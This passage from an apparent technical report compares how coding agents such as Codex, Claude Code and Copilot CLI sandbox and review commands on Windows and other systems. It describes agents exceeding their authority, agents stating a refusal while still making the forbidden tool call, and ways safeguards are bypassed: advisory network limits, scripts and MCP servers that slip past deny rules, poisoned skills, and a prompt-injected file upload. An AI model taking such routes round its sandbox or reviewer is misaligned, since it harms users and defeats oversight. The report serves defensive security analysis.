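The prototype's network restrictions were much weaker. OpenAI wanted it to work without administrator rights, and installing a firewall rule generally requires them. Codex instead set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and made Git's remote connections fail. It also placed dummy versions of the SSH programs where the shell would find them before the real ones.

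These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but only those that used the altered settings. Wiesen calls the measures advisory and writes that hostile code could easily bypass them. Harmless programs with their own networking code could also bypass them unintentionally.

Windows Firewall could enforce the limit, but it couldn't single out the agent's commands, because a rule can't match an artificial SID on a token's list. A rule for the user would also have covered the user's own programs, and a rule for Python would have blocked every Python program on the computer. OpenAI instead ran the commands as a different Windows user, which meant giving up its goal of avoiding administrator rights.

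In the final design, Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account, and Codex uses the online account for commands that may reach the network. Commands still run under a write-restricted token, so the limits on writing stay the same. An administrator has to approve the setup, but Codex itself then runs with normal rights.

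The separate accounts caused two problems. One Windows user can't normally read another's profile folder, so the setup program has to grant the sandbox accounts access to the real user's profile folder and to other common folders. It does this in the background because it can be slow. Codex, which runs as the real user, also couldn't reliably start a process under a sandbox account's restricted token. It now starts a small helper program as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the token and launches the command.

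Vaughan (2026), in *Codex on Windows*, reports that the Codex desktop app arrived on Windows on 4 March 2026 with a native sandbox that used these accounts. The prototype remains as a fallback called `unelevated`, which Codex uses when it can't finish the stronger setup, for example because the user declines the administrator prompt or a company's policy forbids new accounts or firewall rules. Sometimes the setup succeeds but company policy doesn't let the sandbox accounts log on, so commands fail with an error.

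The fallback weakens coverage more for some operations than for others. Windows enforces the limits on deleting files outside the project in both modes, but it enforces the limits on uploading files to the internet only in the stronger mode. This difference is serious because commands can read most of the user's files in either mode. It will mostly affect people on locked-down company laptops, whose employers may well have thought the restrictions made them safer.

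The Windows sandbox has more parts than its macOS counterpart, and its rules are slow to change because they are stored as permissions on real folders. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, in Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation tools held up but the software its engineers had built around them failed. That gives some reason for caution about OpenAI's Windows design, which uses new programs to set up and connect access control lists, tokens and the firewall, all long-established parts of Windows.

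Microsoft now offers a development kit, MXC, that gives programmers one interface for bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and a "process container" on Windows 11 from version 24H2. Origin analysed the code and found that the Windows container uses one of three levels of isolation, depending on what the computer supports. The top level relies on a new Windows sandbox function whose name still begins with "Experimental". The developer Jarkko Sakkinen has released Landstrip, which applies one set of rules on all three systems and uses AppContainer on Windows. These tools bring Windows closer to a standard sandbox, but two Windows computers may still get different protection from the same program.

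### Claude Code on Windows

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can run without approval, which Anthropic reports reduced permission prompts by 84%. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so the command gate, the AI reviewer or the user must decide whether to allow those commands there.

An organisation that considers the sandbox essential can set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox can't run. With this setting, Claude Code never starts on native Windows. Anthropic suggests that companies with a mix of operating systems either apply the setting only on macOS and Linux, or have Windows users work inside WSL2 or a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel). The first option is easier, but it leaves Windows users without the sandbox.

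Refusing to run can also frustrate users. In the forum thread *Request for official clarification on Windows sandbox support*, a user of Google's agent AGY complains that it stops with a message that Windows sandboxing is unsupported, and asks for a fallback or workaround. Falling back to running commands unprotected, as Claude Code does by default, would resolve the complaint but leave the user without a sandbox.

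Even when the sandbox works, Claude Code may retry a command outside it if the sandbox's limits made the command fail. Depending on the mode, the user or the AI reviewer decides whether to allow the retry, but if a rule already allows the command, that rule also approves the retry without a prompt. The weaknesses of text matching then matter again, even on macOS and Linux. Administrators can turn these retries off.

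Anthropic has an early Windows sandbox. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside audit of the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox, describes its use of a dedicated account, network blocking, file permissions and a restricted token. Codex uses largely the same components. Grida found that the Windows version did not yet match the macOS and Linux ones, and advised developers who use the package to turn off features that need a sandbox until they properly support Windows.

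### The PowerShell tool

Windows users of Claude Code originally ran commands through Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows. In the last week of March 2026, Anthropic added an opt-in preview of a tool that runs PowerShell directly (Anthropic, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). Auto mode, which has an AI reviewer, entered preview the same week, but at first it didn't work with the PowerShell tool. The sandbox didn't support the tool on Windows either.

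On native Windows, neither Bash nor PowerShell commands ran in a sandbox, but only PowerShell lacked the reviewer. Rules and parsing also had to be rebuilt for PowerShell, and companies had to update their own checks. A hook that inspects only Bash commands doesn't run when the agent uses PowerShell, so Anthropic tells administrators to make such hooks match both tools.

About a month later, Claude Code began to run on Windows without Git Bash, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). Anthropic's *Tools reference* now describes the PowerShell tool as automatic on computers without Git Bash and on by default for many users who have Git Bash. When the tool is on, Claude treats PowerShell as its main shell. The current list of limitations no longer includes auto mode but still includes the lack of sandboxing on Windows.

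The same tool can run inside the sandbox on Linux and macOS, where few people need PowerShell. The remaining gap therefore comes from the operating system and has little to do with PowerShell as a language. Starting with an opt-in preview reasonably limited the risk while the filters were incomplete. Anthropic then made the tool a default before one of the filters existed, probably because Windows users already had no sandbox.

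### Defaults and failures compared

The table is based on current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which can run commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

| Agent | System | Mechanism | Default | If the mechanism cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | macOS | Seatbelt | On | Seatbelt is part of macOS, so no package can be missing |
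| Codex | Linux, WSL2 | Bubblewrap | On | Landlock serves as a backup, according to OpenOxide |
| Codex | Native Windows | Sandbox accounts, restricted tokens, file permissions and firewall rules | On | Codex falls back to a mode with weaker network limits; some policy conflicts make commands fail |
| Claude Code | macOS | Seatbelt | Off | Commands run unsandboxed, unless a setting makes Claude Code exit |
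| Claude Code | Linux, WSL2 | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Off | Commands run unsandboxed, unless a setting makes Claude Code exit |
| Claude Code | Native Windows | None | None | Commands run unsandboxed, unless a setting makes Claude Code exit |
| Claude Cowork, local sessions | macOS, Windows | Linux virtual machine | On | Shell commands stop; file and web tools continue |

Codex's fallback on Windows keeps running commands and still enforces limits on writing, but its network limits become only advisory, so it neither fully fails open nor fully fails closed. This is better than no sandbox, but a user who doesn't notice the change may still rely on the network limits.

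### One virtual machine for several systems

A virtual machine avoids most of these differences by giving the agent the same operating system everywhere. Local Cowork sessions run the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine, which uses Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows. Developers can then write rules and tests for one shell, and the quoting problems between PowerShell and cmd don't arise.

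Anthropic chose this design because Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgment. A programmer may be able to tell whether a Bash command is dangerous, but an office worker using Cowork shouldn't have to. The virtual machine has its own kernel, file system and list of processes. The only user files in it are those in folders the user has shared, and login credentials stay outside it.

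A shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The third option comes close to blocking an operation rather than specific commands. The agent can't remove a file from the folder with any command, although it may still ruin the file's contents.

In the first version of Cowork, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine. Unlike Claude Code, it had no process outside the sandbox that could permit exceptions. An attacker's prompt or a tired user might get such a process to permit one. But if the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to communicate with databases and other programs on the user's computer.

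Anthropic judges that moving the control loop reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still limits any code that the agent runs. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent's file tools now work directly on the user's computer under the application's own permission checks. The common boundary therefore now covers only commands and code.

A full virtual machine also has drawbacks that an ordinary sandbox avoids. It has to boot, and Anthropic rates it as the hardest to set up of the options listed for Claude Code. The separation that makes it safe can hinder programmers, who want the agent to use their own tools and settings. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox for much the same reason. Company security software also can't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that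 they don't replace live monitoring.

A virtual machine also doesn't stop harm that uses a permitted route. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own login token. The flaw would have been the same on macOS and Windows, and one fix could cover both, because they used the same virtual machine.

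By October 2026, Cowork was running new sessions in the cloud by default, each in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Where code runs therefore doesn't depend on the user's operating system, but those servers also process the user's files. When the agent needs a file that is still on the user's machine, the request goes through the desktop app, which checks the user's permissions and limits access to the folders the user has connected.

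## File tools, scripts and connected services outside the shell's filter

A sandbox around shell commands doesn't cover an agent's other tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits. Two tools can therefore reach the same file or server under different rules. For example, the sandbox's list of approved domains doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool, and a rule that blocks the web-fetching tool doesn't stop a shell command from contacting the same site.

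### Four routes to one secrets file

Suppose a project folder contains a `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and the team gives Claude Code the deny rule `Read(./.env)`.

The rule works best on the built-in file tools. It stops Claude Code from opening the file or changing it with the main editing tools, even through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another. Claude Code also makes what Anthropic calls a best-effort attempt to apply the rule to its search tools. If the team had blocked `.env` only in the sandbox's settings, the file tool could still have read it.

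The rule also applies to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, such as `cat` and `head`, but not to commands that search a whole folder without naming the files in it.

If the agent runs a script that opens the file, the rule has nothing to match. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) demonstrates this with an exercise that uses a fake secret. With the sandbox off, Claude Code asks the user to approve the script, but the prompt shows only the script's name. With the sandbox on, the script fails because Claude Code copies the paths in its read rules into the sandbox's list, and the operating system then blocks every sandboxed process from opening the file. On native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox, the rule can't protect the file from scripts.

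The agent may also reach the file through an MCP server, a separate program that uses the Model Context Protocol to offer the agent tools, such as access to a database or a folder of documents. Claude Code starts local MCP servers itself, not through the shell tool, so they run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

The read rule doesn't cover these servers either. The team can block a server or one of its tools by name. But Claude Code ignores any MCP rule in a settings file that is meant to restrict a tool's arguments, so the team can't write a rule there that lets the tool read everything except `.env`. Approving each call doesn't add such a limit, because the approval prompt doesn't restrict which paths the server's process can open (*My Credentials, Please*, 2026). Unless the team blocks the tool, only the server's own code determines whether it will read the file.

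| Route to `.env` | Deny rule for reading | Sandbox, when on |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tool | Blocks | Does not apply |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | Blocks | Blocks |
| Script that opens the file itself | Does not match | Blocks |
| Local MCP server | Does not match | Does not apply |

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) gives a more detailed count. Roy uses Claude Code on a physics simulation that includes confidential source files. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the agent must not. Roy lists fifteen routes by which their contents could reach the agent. The sandbox alone covers seven, the permission rules alone cover one, both cover another two, and neither covers the remaining five. In those five, a program that the rules already permit, such as a build tool or an MCP server, reads the file for the agent.

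These figures describe one installation. Roy classified the routes by himself, mostly by reasoning from the documentation, and tried only two of them. Still, each filter stopped something the other missed, which is a good reason to keep both.

Adding commands to the denylist helped less and less. In five weeks Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586. The first revision added 118 new command names, the next two added 13 and 4, and the last added none. The list also caused false alarms. Over seven weeks the harness refused 64 commands, and 54 of these were chains in which only one command had broken a rule.

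Other products have similar gaps. According to documentation that Roy quotes, Cursor can't stop its agent's terminal and MCP tools from accessing files on the user's ignore list. GitHub lets organisations exclude files from its Copilot assistant, but the exclusion doesn't work in Copilot's command-line agent or in its agent mode in code editors.

### Labels that tools give themselves

The harness can at least ask the user before it passes a call to an MCP server, but it needs a way to identify dangerous calls. Servers can provide one by labelling a tool as read-only or destructive. Codex relies on these labels. According to OpenAI, a call to a tool labelled destructive always needs approval, even if the tool is also labelled read-only.

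This rule depends on accurate labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the decision through the source code of Codex's command-line version and found that it also asks before running tools with no labels, so a missing label only adds a prompt. But if a server's author labels a deletion tool as harmless, by mistake or on purpose, Codex may run it without asking. Under the MCP specification, client software is to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

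Many tools have no labels, and some existing labels may not reflect anyone's judgment. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that 26.0% had no labels and another 39.9% had the same combination of four labels. It concludes that the presence of a label is weak evidence that someone chose it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined a smaller collection, in which only 325 of 1,856 tools had labels.

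Most agent software doesn't use the labels. Yao and colleagues studied 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits for building agents. Only Codex based its default decision on the labels, although VS Code also skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. Seven asked before ordinary MCP calls, one used an AI reviewer, and 32 had no approval step by default.

The servers rarely require confirmation either. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation step of their own. Some servers send the user a confirmation request through the agent's software, but not all software can display it. Of 168 tools that used these requests by default, 130 could still run when the request couldn't reach the user. Thirty of them ran without confirmation, and the other 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could supply itself.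 The same tool may therefore require confirmation in one application and delete without it in another. The developers of one mapping server left its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the clients in the study did not.

Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools in their sample with 25 open-source applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source products lowered the share to 47.5%. These figures weight every pair equally, so they don't show how often real users go unprotected.

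If every application asked for approval unless a tool's labels declared it safe, the share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labelled harmless, so this figure roughly measures how much the method depends on accurate labels. It is probably too low, because the search program used to build the sample missed many destructive tools. The change would also produce many more prompts. Among harmless tools that the search program had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Since users approve nearly every prompt they see, the added prompts would protect them less than these figures suggest.

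### How Copilot CLI looks for paths

GitHub's terminal agent, Copilot CLI, tries to apply the same path limits to file tools, search tools and shell commands. By default, the limits allow access to the current folder, its subfolders and the system's temporary folder.

A file tool receives the path as a separate argument, so the software can check it directly. In a shell command, the software first has to find the path in the text. GitHub explains that Copilot CLI splits the text into pieces and picks out those that look like paths. It may miss a path inside a complicated shell construct. It fills in only a few common variables, such as the one for the home directory, so it may incorrectly handle a path that depends on a variable from the user's project. It follows symbolic links for existing files, but not for files that the command will create.

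Copilot CLI similarly searches for web addresses in the text of certain network commands, but doesn't detect an address that a command reads from a configuration file. The filter covers the file and web tools better than shell commands with the same effect.

GitHub's names for its permissions can also mislead. *Allowing and denying tool use* describes denying `write` as blocking all file writing, but GitHub's configuration guide specifies that `write` doesn't cover shell commands, which have their own permission. A user who denies only `write` could still approve a shell command that changes files. GitHub does offer a sandbox for the agent's commands, and the sandbox doesn't have to guess paths from text.

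### Approved commands that run new code

A rule that allows `npm test` lets the agent run whatever code the project defines as its tests, which the agent may have just written. An agent that can edit the project and run its tests can therefore run almost any code. The command gate checks only the text of the command, so it doesn't detect changes to the code that the command runs.

Build tools raise the same problem, because they follow recipes stored in the project. Roy concludes that a build is trustworthy only if the agent can't change its recipe or its options. Package managers download other people's code, which neither the user nor the agent has read. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) cite a March 2026 attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, as one of several recent compromises of this kind.

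Blocking all these commands would make a coding agent much less useful. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that agents are useful largely because they can compile a program, read the errors, fix them and try again without waiting for a person. They also list installing missing packages as a benefit.

A sandbox covers tests and build scripts better than a list of commands does, because they inherit its limits. Some tools don't work in a sandbox, so Claude Code lets users exempt them. It applies an exemption only if every command in the line qualifies, and a script that calls an exempt tool stays in the sandbox. But Anthropic warns that a broad exemption can cover a program that follows instructions from a file in the project. Claude could then write that file and have the program act on it outside the sandbox. If a tool needs only one more folder or website, allowing access to it within the sandbox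 is much safer than exempting the tool.

### Tests with reusable instructions

Agents also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a type of task, often with example code and helper scripts. A skill can change what the agent does with tools that the user has already approved. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when someone has tampered with a skill or the files around it.

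Researchers built 155 test cases from 47 ordinary tasks, such as repairing a program or making a chart. The user's request was harmless in every case, and the harmful influence came from the skill and its supporting files. Each case had its own program that checked the files and records the agent left behind for evidence of the unsafe result. In one case, an agent building a web page included a local password in the finished page. The user had asked for the page, so a filter that checked only whether the agent could write that file would have allowed it.

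The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases with Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and in 50.3% with Codex running GLM-5.1. The other seven combinations of harness and model fell in between. The harness made a difference for some models. The success rate against GLM-5.1 was only 33.5% in Claude Code, whereas the rate against MiniMax-M2.7 was about equally high in both harnesses. All the models are older than the best current ones, and the rates apply to deliberate attacks, so they don't predict how often a normal skill causes harm.

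Attacks could succeed without disrupting the user's task. In a subset of 60 cases with Codex and GPT-5.4, Codex fully completed the task in 19 runs, and the attack also succeeded in 8 of those. A user who checked only whether the work was finished could easily have missed the harm. In 20 cases that depended on what a supporting file did when it ran or on information it stored, an average of 11.3 attacks succeeded with the files in place and only one after Jin and colleagues removed them.

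Jin and colleagues also tested runtime guardrails for Claude Code, which combined deny rules, checks before each tool call and scans for secrets and planted instructions. With GLM-5.1, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 60 cases without the guardrails and in 20 with them. The guardrails blocked eight tool calls across six cases, but in four of those cases the agent still produced the unsafe result. Safety instructions for Codex worked somewhat better. They cut successful attacks from 25 to 18, but fully completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15. When the researchers repeated the Codex test without defenses, the attacks succeeded 25 times in one run and 29 in another, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

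### One boundary around the whole agent

Anthropic's remedy for the gaps between tools is to run the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox package. The file tools, hooks, local MCP servers and shell commands are then subject to the same limits. If the `.env` file stays outside, none of them can reach it.

The boundary can't protect a file that the work requires. Roy's agent already ran in a container, which blocked none of the fifteen routes, because the confidential files had to be in the project folder for the program to build. Roy considers hiding the files in a separate user account, which would run the build and return only a filtered result. But compiler errors often quote the lines that caused them, so the filter would have to either leak some of the protected text or remove errors the agent could use to fix its code.

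OpenAI also warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the agent's own login credentials. Vyskočil and colleagues at first expected a container to be enough for Terok, their open-source environment for coding agents, but later added a firewall for outgoing connections, a store that keeps passwords and keys outside the container, and a private copy of the code repository. The agent can change the copy freely, but a person has to review the changes before they reach the real repository. Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that this review is a burden and that deliberately hidden changes would be hard to spot.

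A single boundary also cuts off local programs that the agent may need, which is partly why Cowork's local MCP servers now run outside its virtual machine. A container can block the connection to a remote service, such as a company's database server, but once it allows the connection, it can't control which records the server deletes. For those operations, the team still needs approval prompts or a server account without permission to delete.

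## AI reviewers and model refusals across programming languages and interfaces

An AI reviewer reads the proposed action together with the user's request and judges what the action would do. It can therefore try to assess whether the user wanted a particular branch deleted. Command lists, which match text, and sandboxes, which limit access to files and the network, cannot assess this. The reviewer also needs no separate parser for each shell, so one reviewer could in principle check a deletion in Bash, in PowerShell or through a database tool. The acting model could recognise the danger itself and refuse.

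### What Claude Code's reviewer reads and decides

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's prose and the output of tools, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen mix, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

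The reviewer's instructions are to judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate what the script does. It should also treat a chain of commands as a single action.

The rest of the instructions are policy written in ordinary prose. Anthropic advises companies to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already configured for it. Some blocks are absolute, including the one on sending internal data to outsiders, but a written exception or an explicit request from the user can override others. For example, a user can authorise a force push, which overwrites a repository's history, by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

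The verdict therefore depends heavily on who appears to be asking. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access such defences leave open, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose chosen tool calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is reasonable in a product that serves the user, but it means that a test can produce very different block rates for the same commands.

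The reviewer works in two passes. The first gives only a yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking, while the second reasons through the case. After a block, the agent usually receives the name of the rule that applied, such as "Data Exfiltration". Claude Code fails closed when it gets no verdict, including when it can't read the answer or a company's proxy cuts the answer short on its way from Anthropic's servers.

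### Actions that skip the reviewer

Many actions never reach the reviewer because Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project. When auto mode starts, it suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as a rule for every Python command, but it keeps narrow ones. A rule that allows `npm test` therefore still lets newly written test code run without review. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every allow rule for Bash and PowerShell, but it delays each command.

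Tool calls inside a program can also escape individual review. In a feature called Code Mode, the agent writes code that calls several tools. According to Anthropic, the reviewer checks this code once before it runs but does not check the calls the code then makes.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarises a stress test that suggests these exemptions matter. The testers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 through 128 scenarios, which varied how many objects an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The published counts imply that 51 of these 115 never reached the reviewer. The reviewer missed 64 (70%) of the 91 out-of-authority actions it did check, and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable actions it reviewed.

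These figures are second-hand, and another Claude model did the grading, with human checks. They are far worse than Anthropic's own miss rates. Those were 17% for real overeager actions and 5.7% for 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised. Hard cases can easily produce a higher miss rate than ordinary work, but a difference this large is a good reason not to treat 17% as a general rate.

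Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes prompted by the first attacks. The main change gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved work, because a lack of context had evidently caused some of the misses.

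Anthropic doesn't break any of these rates down by shell or operating system. The 17% figure is for Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code now sends its review requests to Sonnet 5 by default.

### CARE and the limits of a Bash reviewer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use a model much more sparingly. Their filter first rewrites a command into a standard form without running it. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. The first reflects the kind of program, the second the files it touches and whether it writes to them, the third any match with 139 known attack patterns, and the fourth any suspicious structure. A weighted sum gives the risk:

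risk = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command with a risk score below 0.15 and blocks one with a score of 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it asks a model, unless one piece of evidence is strong enough to block the command on its own. For example, a command that copies a finished program to another machine scores 0.40 for the program, 0.75 for the pattern and zero for the rest. Its risk score is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the limit for an automatic block. The model judged this command safe, so CARE let it run.

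On 549 Bash commands, 220 of them dangerous, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the others. It consulted the model only 23 times. The model's only contribution was to release three harmless transfers that the fixed checks would have blocked, and it didn't raise the number of dangerous commands caught. When the same model judged every command without the fixed checks, it caught 67.3% of the dangerous ones, with a false alarm rate of 11.3%.

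When few commands are dangerous, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can block more harmless commands than dangerous ones. If 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76 of them, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 harmless commands.

The fixed checks depend on a parser for Bash-like shells and a lexicon of about 250 program names. Liu and colleagues limit CARE to Bash and its simpler relative sh on Linux. They rewrapped 65 dangerous Bash commands for three related shells. CARE caught 89% in Bash, 100% in zsh and dash, and 85% in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools whose built-in commands sometimes behave differently. These shells have much in common, so the small differences in results are weak evidence of how CARE would perform in PowerShell, which would need a new parser and lexicon.

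A model that judges commands directly has no such parts to rebuild, but its prompt can still be written for one platform. The comparison judge's prompt describes it as "a security analyst specialized in Linux shell-command risk assessment". Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this wording affects the verdict, and it might make no difference to a capable model. But a team that reused the prompt for PowerShell would give the model no help with dangers that exist only on Windows.

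The comparison judge also fails open, unlike CARE's own judge, which fails closed. The software around the comparison judge allows a command unless the judge's answer contains the word "dangerous", so a garbled reply counts as approval.

Anthropic's default policy depends less on one platform. Many of its rules concern Git and cloud tools, whose commands look much the same in any shell, and its rule on forced deletion gives examples in both Bash and PowerShell. The rule on shared temporary folders names only Unix locations but also covers any other shared scratch folder, so a model should be able to infer that it applies on Windows.

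### Refusals in plain language, Bash and Python

In *RedCode* (2024), Guo and colleagues studied whether an agent's own refusals depend on the form of a request. They started with risky Python code, rewrote it in Bash and described it in plain language, producing more than 4,000 test cases. The agents refused plain-language requests less often than requests written as code.

A model that judged only the effect should have treated the versions alike. The difference may not be a flaw, though, because code states exactly which file it will delete, while a description can leave the danger vague. The agents also ran on models that are now more than two years old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models.

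Research from 2026 has turned to the difference between what models say and what they do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, some requests that models refused in chat still led to unsafe calls when tools were available. *Mind the GAP*, as recounted by Liu and colleagues, found that an agent may write a refusal and still make the forbidden tool call, so a person watching the conversation could easily believe that no call had been made. Both papers compare chat with tool use, so they don't show whether a model refuses less in PowerShell than in Bash or Python.

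Liu and colleagues reused RedCode's prompts with a newer open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They collected 600 Bash commands that the model wrote in response to harmful requests and ran them in a container. With no filter, 449 of the commands (74.8%) worked. The model was therefore willing to write working commands for many of the requests, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many it declined, so these figures don't give a refusal rate.

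On the same 600 commands, adding a model judge to CARE's fixed checks raised the share that got through and worked from 37.3% to 52.5%, because the judge released commands that the fixed checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the same model wrote and judged the commands. If they are right, a reviewer can miss the same problems as the agent it checks. In Claude Code, the agent and the reviewer are both Claude models, although the reviewer doesn't see the agent's reasoning.

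### What models know about PowerShell

A model can refuse or block a dangerous command only if it knows what the command does, and it may know some languages less well than others. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on PowerShell with a benchmark called SecGenEval-PS. The benchmark has 133 prompts that ask for a script and 400 existing scripts whose security problems the model has to find and then fix. The answer key comes from PSScriptAnalyzer, a Microsoft tool that checks scripts against fixed rules without running them.

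Without special guidance, more than 60% of the PowerShell scripts that GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote were insecure. The models also had trouble locating problems in existing scripts and telling similar rules apart, which is closer to a reviewer's work. Zhang and colleagues partly blame the training data, which includes many bad examples. In a sample of 100,000 public PowerShell scripts, 47% set off at least one warning or error.

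The 60% figure should be read with some caution. The analyser's rules include style and readability, so an "insecure" script isn't necessarily destructive. The benchmark has no Bash counterpart, and the same models might have done just as badly in Bash. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also well behind current models. The benchmark doesn't test refusals either, and a model that writes careless scripts can still recognise an order to wipe a disk.

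The weakness also looks fixable, since a company could probably train its reviewer to review PowerShell better. Zhang and colleagues trained small models, one with only 1.7 billion parameters, on insecure scripts paired with explanations and repairs. These models matched or beat much larger general models on the PowerShell tasks.

### Can one reviewer cover every environment?

There is a strong case that a model that understands intent makes separate rules for each environment unnecessary. Deleting someone's home directory does the same harm from Bash, PowerShell or Python, and a capable model has learned about all three. One sentence of policy can therefore cover every form of the deletion, including those in newly released tools, while a denylist would need a new entry for each. It is still difficult to decide whether the user agreed to the action, but the answer doesn't depend on the shell.

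Anthropic found that most of the misses it examined came from misjudged consent, which fits this argument well because better knowledge of command syntax wouldn't have prevented them. But the misses came from a small set of actions in employees' sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say which shells they involved. If nearly all were in Bash, they provide little evidence about how well the reviewer spots danger in PowerShell.

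CARE's tests offer more direct support. Liu and colleagues disguised each of fifty dangerous Bash commands in five ways. A simple list of patterns caught 39.2% of the disguised commands, while the comparison judge caught 98.4%.

The judge also wrongly blocked 25.2% of the harmless commands in the test of disguised commands, so part of its high detection rate came from blocking too readily. It caught only 67.3% of the dangerous commands in the main test, where most weren't disguised. The gap may partly reflect the different commands in the two tests, but the disguise itself may also have made the judge more likely to block. A plain PowerShell deletion has no disguise to trigger a block, so high detection of disguised Bash doesn't guarantee high detection of ordinary commands in a language the model knows less well.

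A reviewer can also understand a command but lack information it needs, such as the value of a variable that names the folder to delete. Anthropic's default rules sensibly require the reviewer to block a forced recursive deletion in Bash or PowerShell if the conversation doesn't show the variable's value. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

That remedy doesn't help when a second shell changes the path, as in the accidental deletions that Cursor users reported on Windows. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to work out how PowerShell and cmd each treat the quotation marks, or follow a Windows-specific rule against passing deletions between the two shells.

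Anthropic still uses rules for particular shells. Claude Code handles the most destructive uses of Bash's `rm` outside the reviewer by default, and no allow rule can approve them. It refuses certain wildcard deletions with PowerShell's `Remove-Item` outright. On Windows machines with Git Bash, a user's deny rule for Bash also turns off the PowerShell tool by default. Anthropic explains that the agent could otherwise run in PowerShell what the rule forbids in Bash. The reviewer might catch such a command, but Anthropic evidently doesn't want a firm prohibition to depend on the reviewer's judgment.

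The reviewer also has to be available. It didn't work with the PowerShell tool at first, and auto mode could become the default on native Windows only from a slightly later version of Claude Code than on macOS and Linux.

None of the tests described here ran one reviewer on the same operations in both Bash and PowerShell, so they can't show whether there is a gap between the two shells or how large it is. The evidence supports using a reviewer largely in place of long lists of command names, but not dropping the firm rules for each shell's most dangerous commands or assuming that an error rate from one shell holds in another.

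## Measuring how much a filter covers

To find out whether a filter works worse in PowerShell than in Bash, a team has to write the same operations in different ways in both shells and compare how many the filter stops. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which versions to test, because a poor choice can hide a real gap or suggest a false one.

### Coverage as a fraction

If F(*o*, *e*) is the set of forms of operation *o* in environment *e*, coverage is:

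C(*o*, *e*) = forms in F(*o*, *e*) that the filter stops ÷ all forms in F(*o*, *e*)

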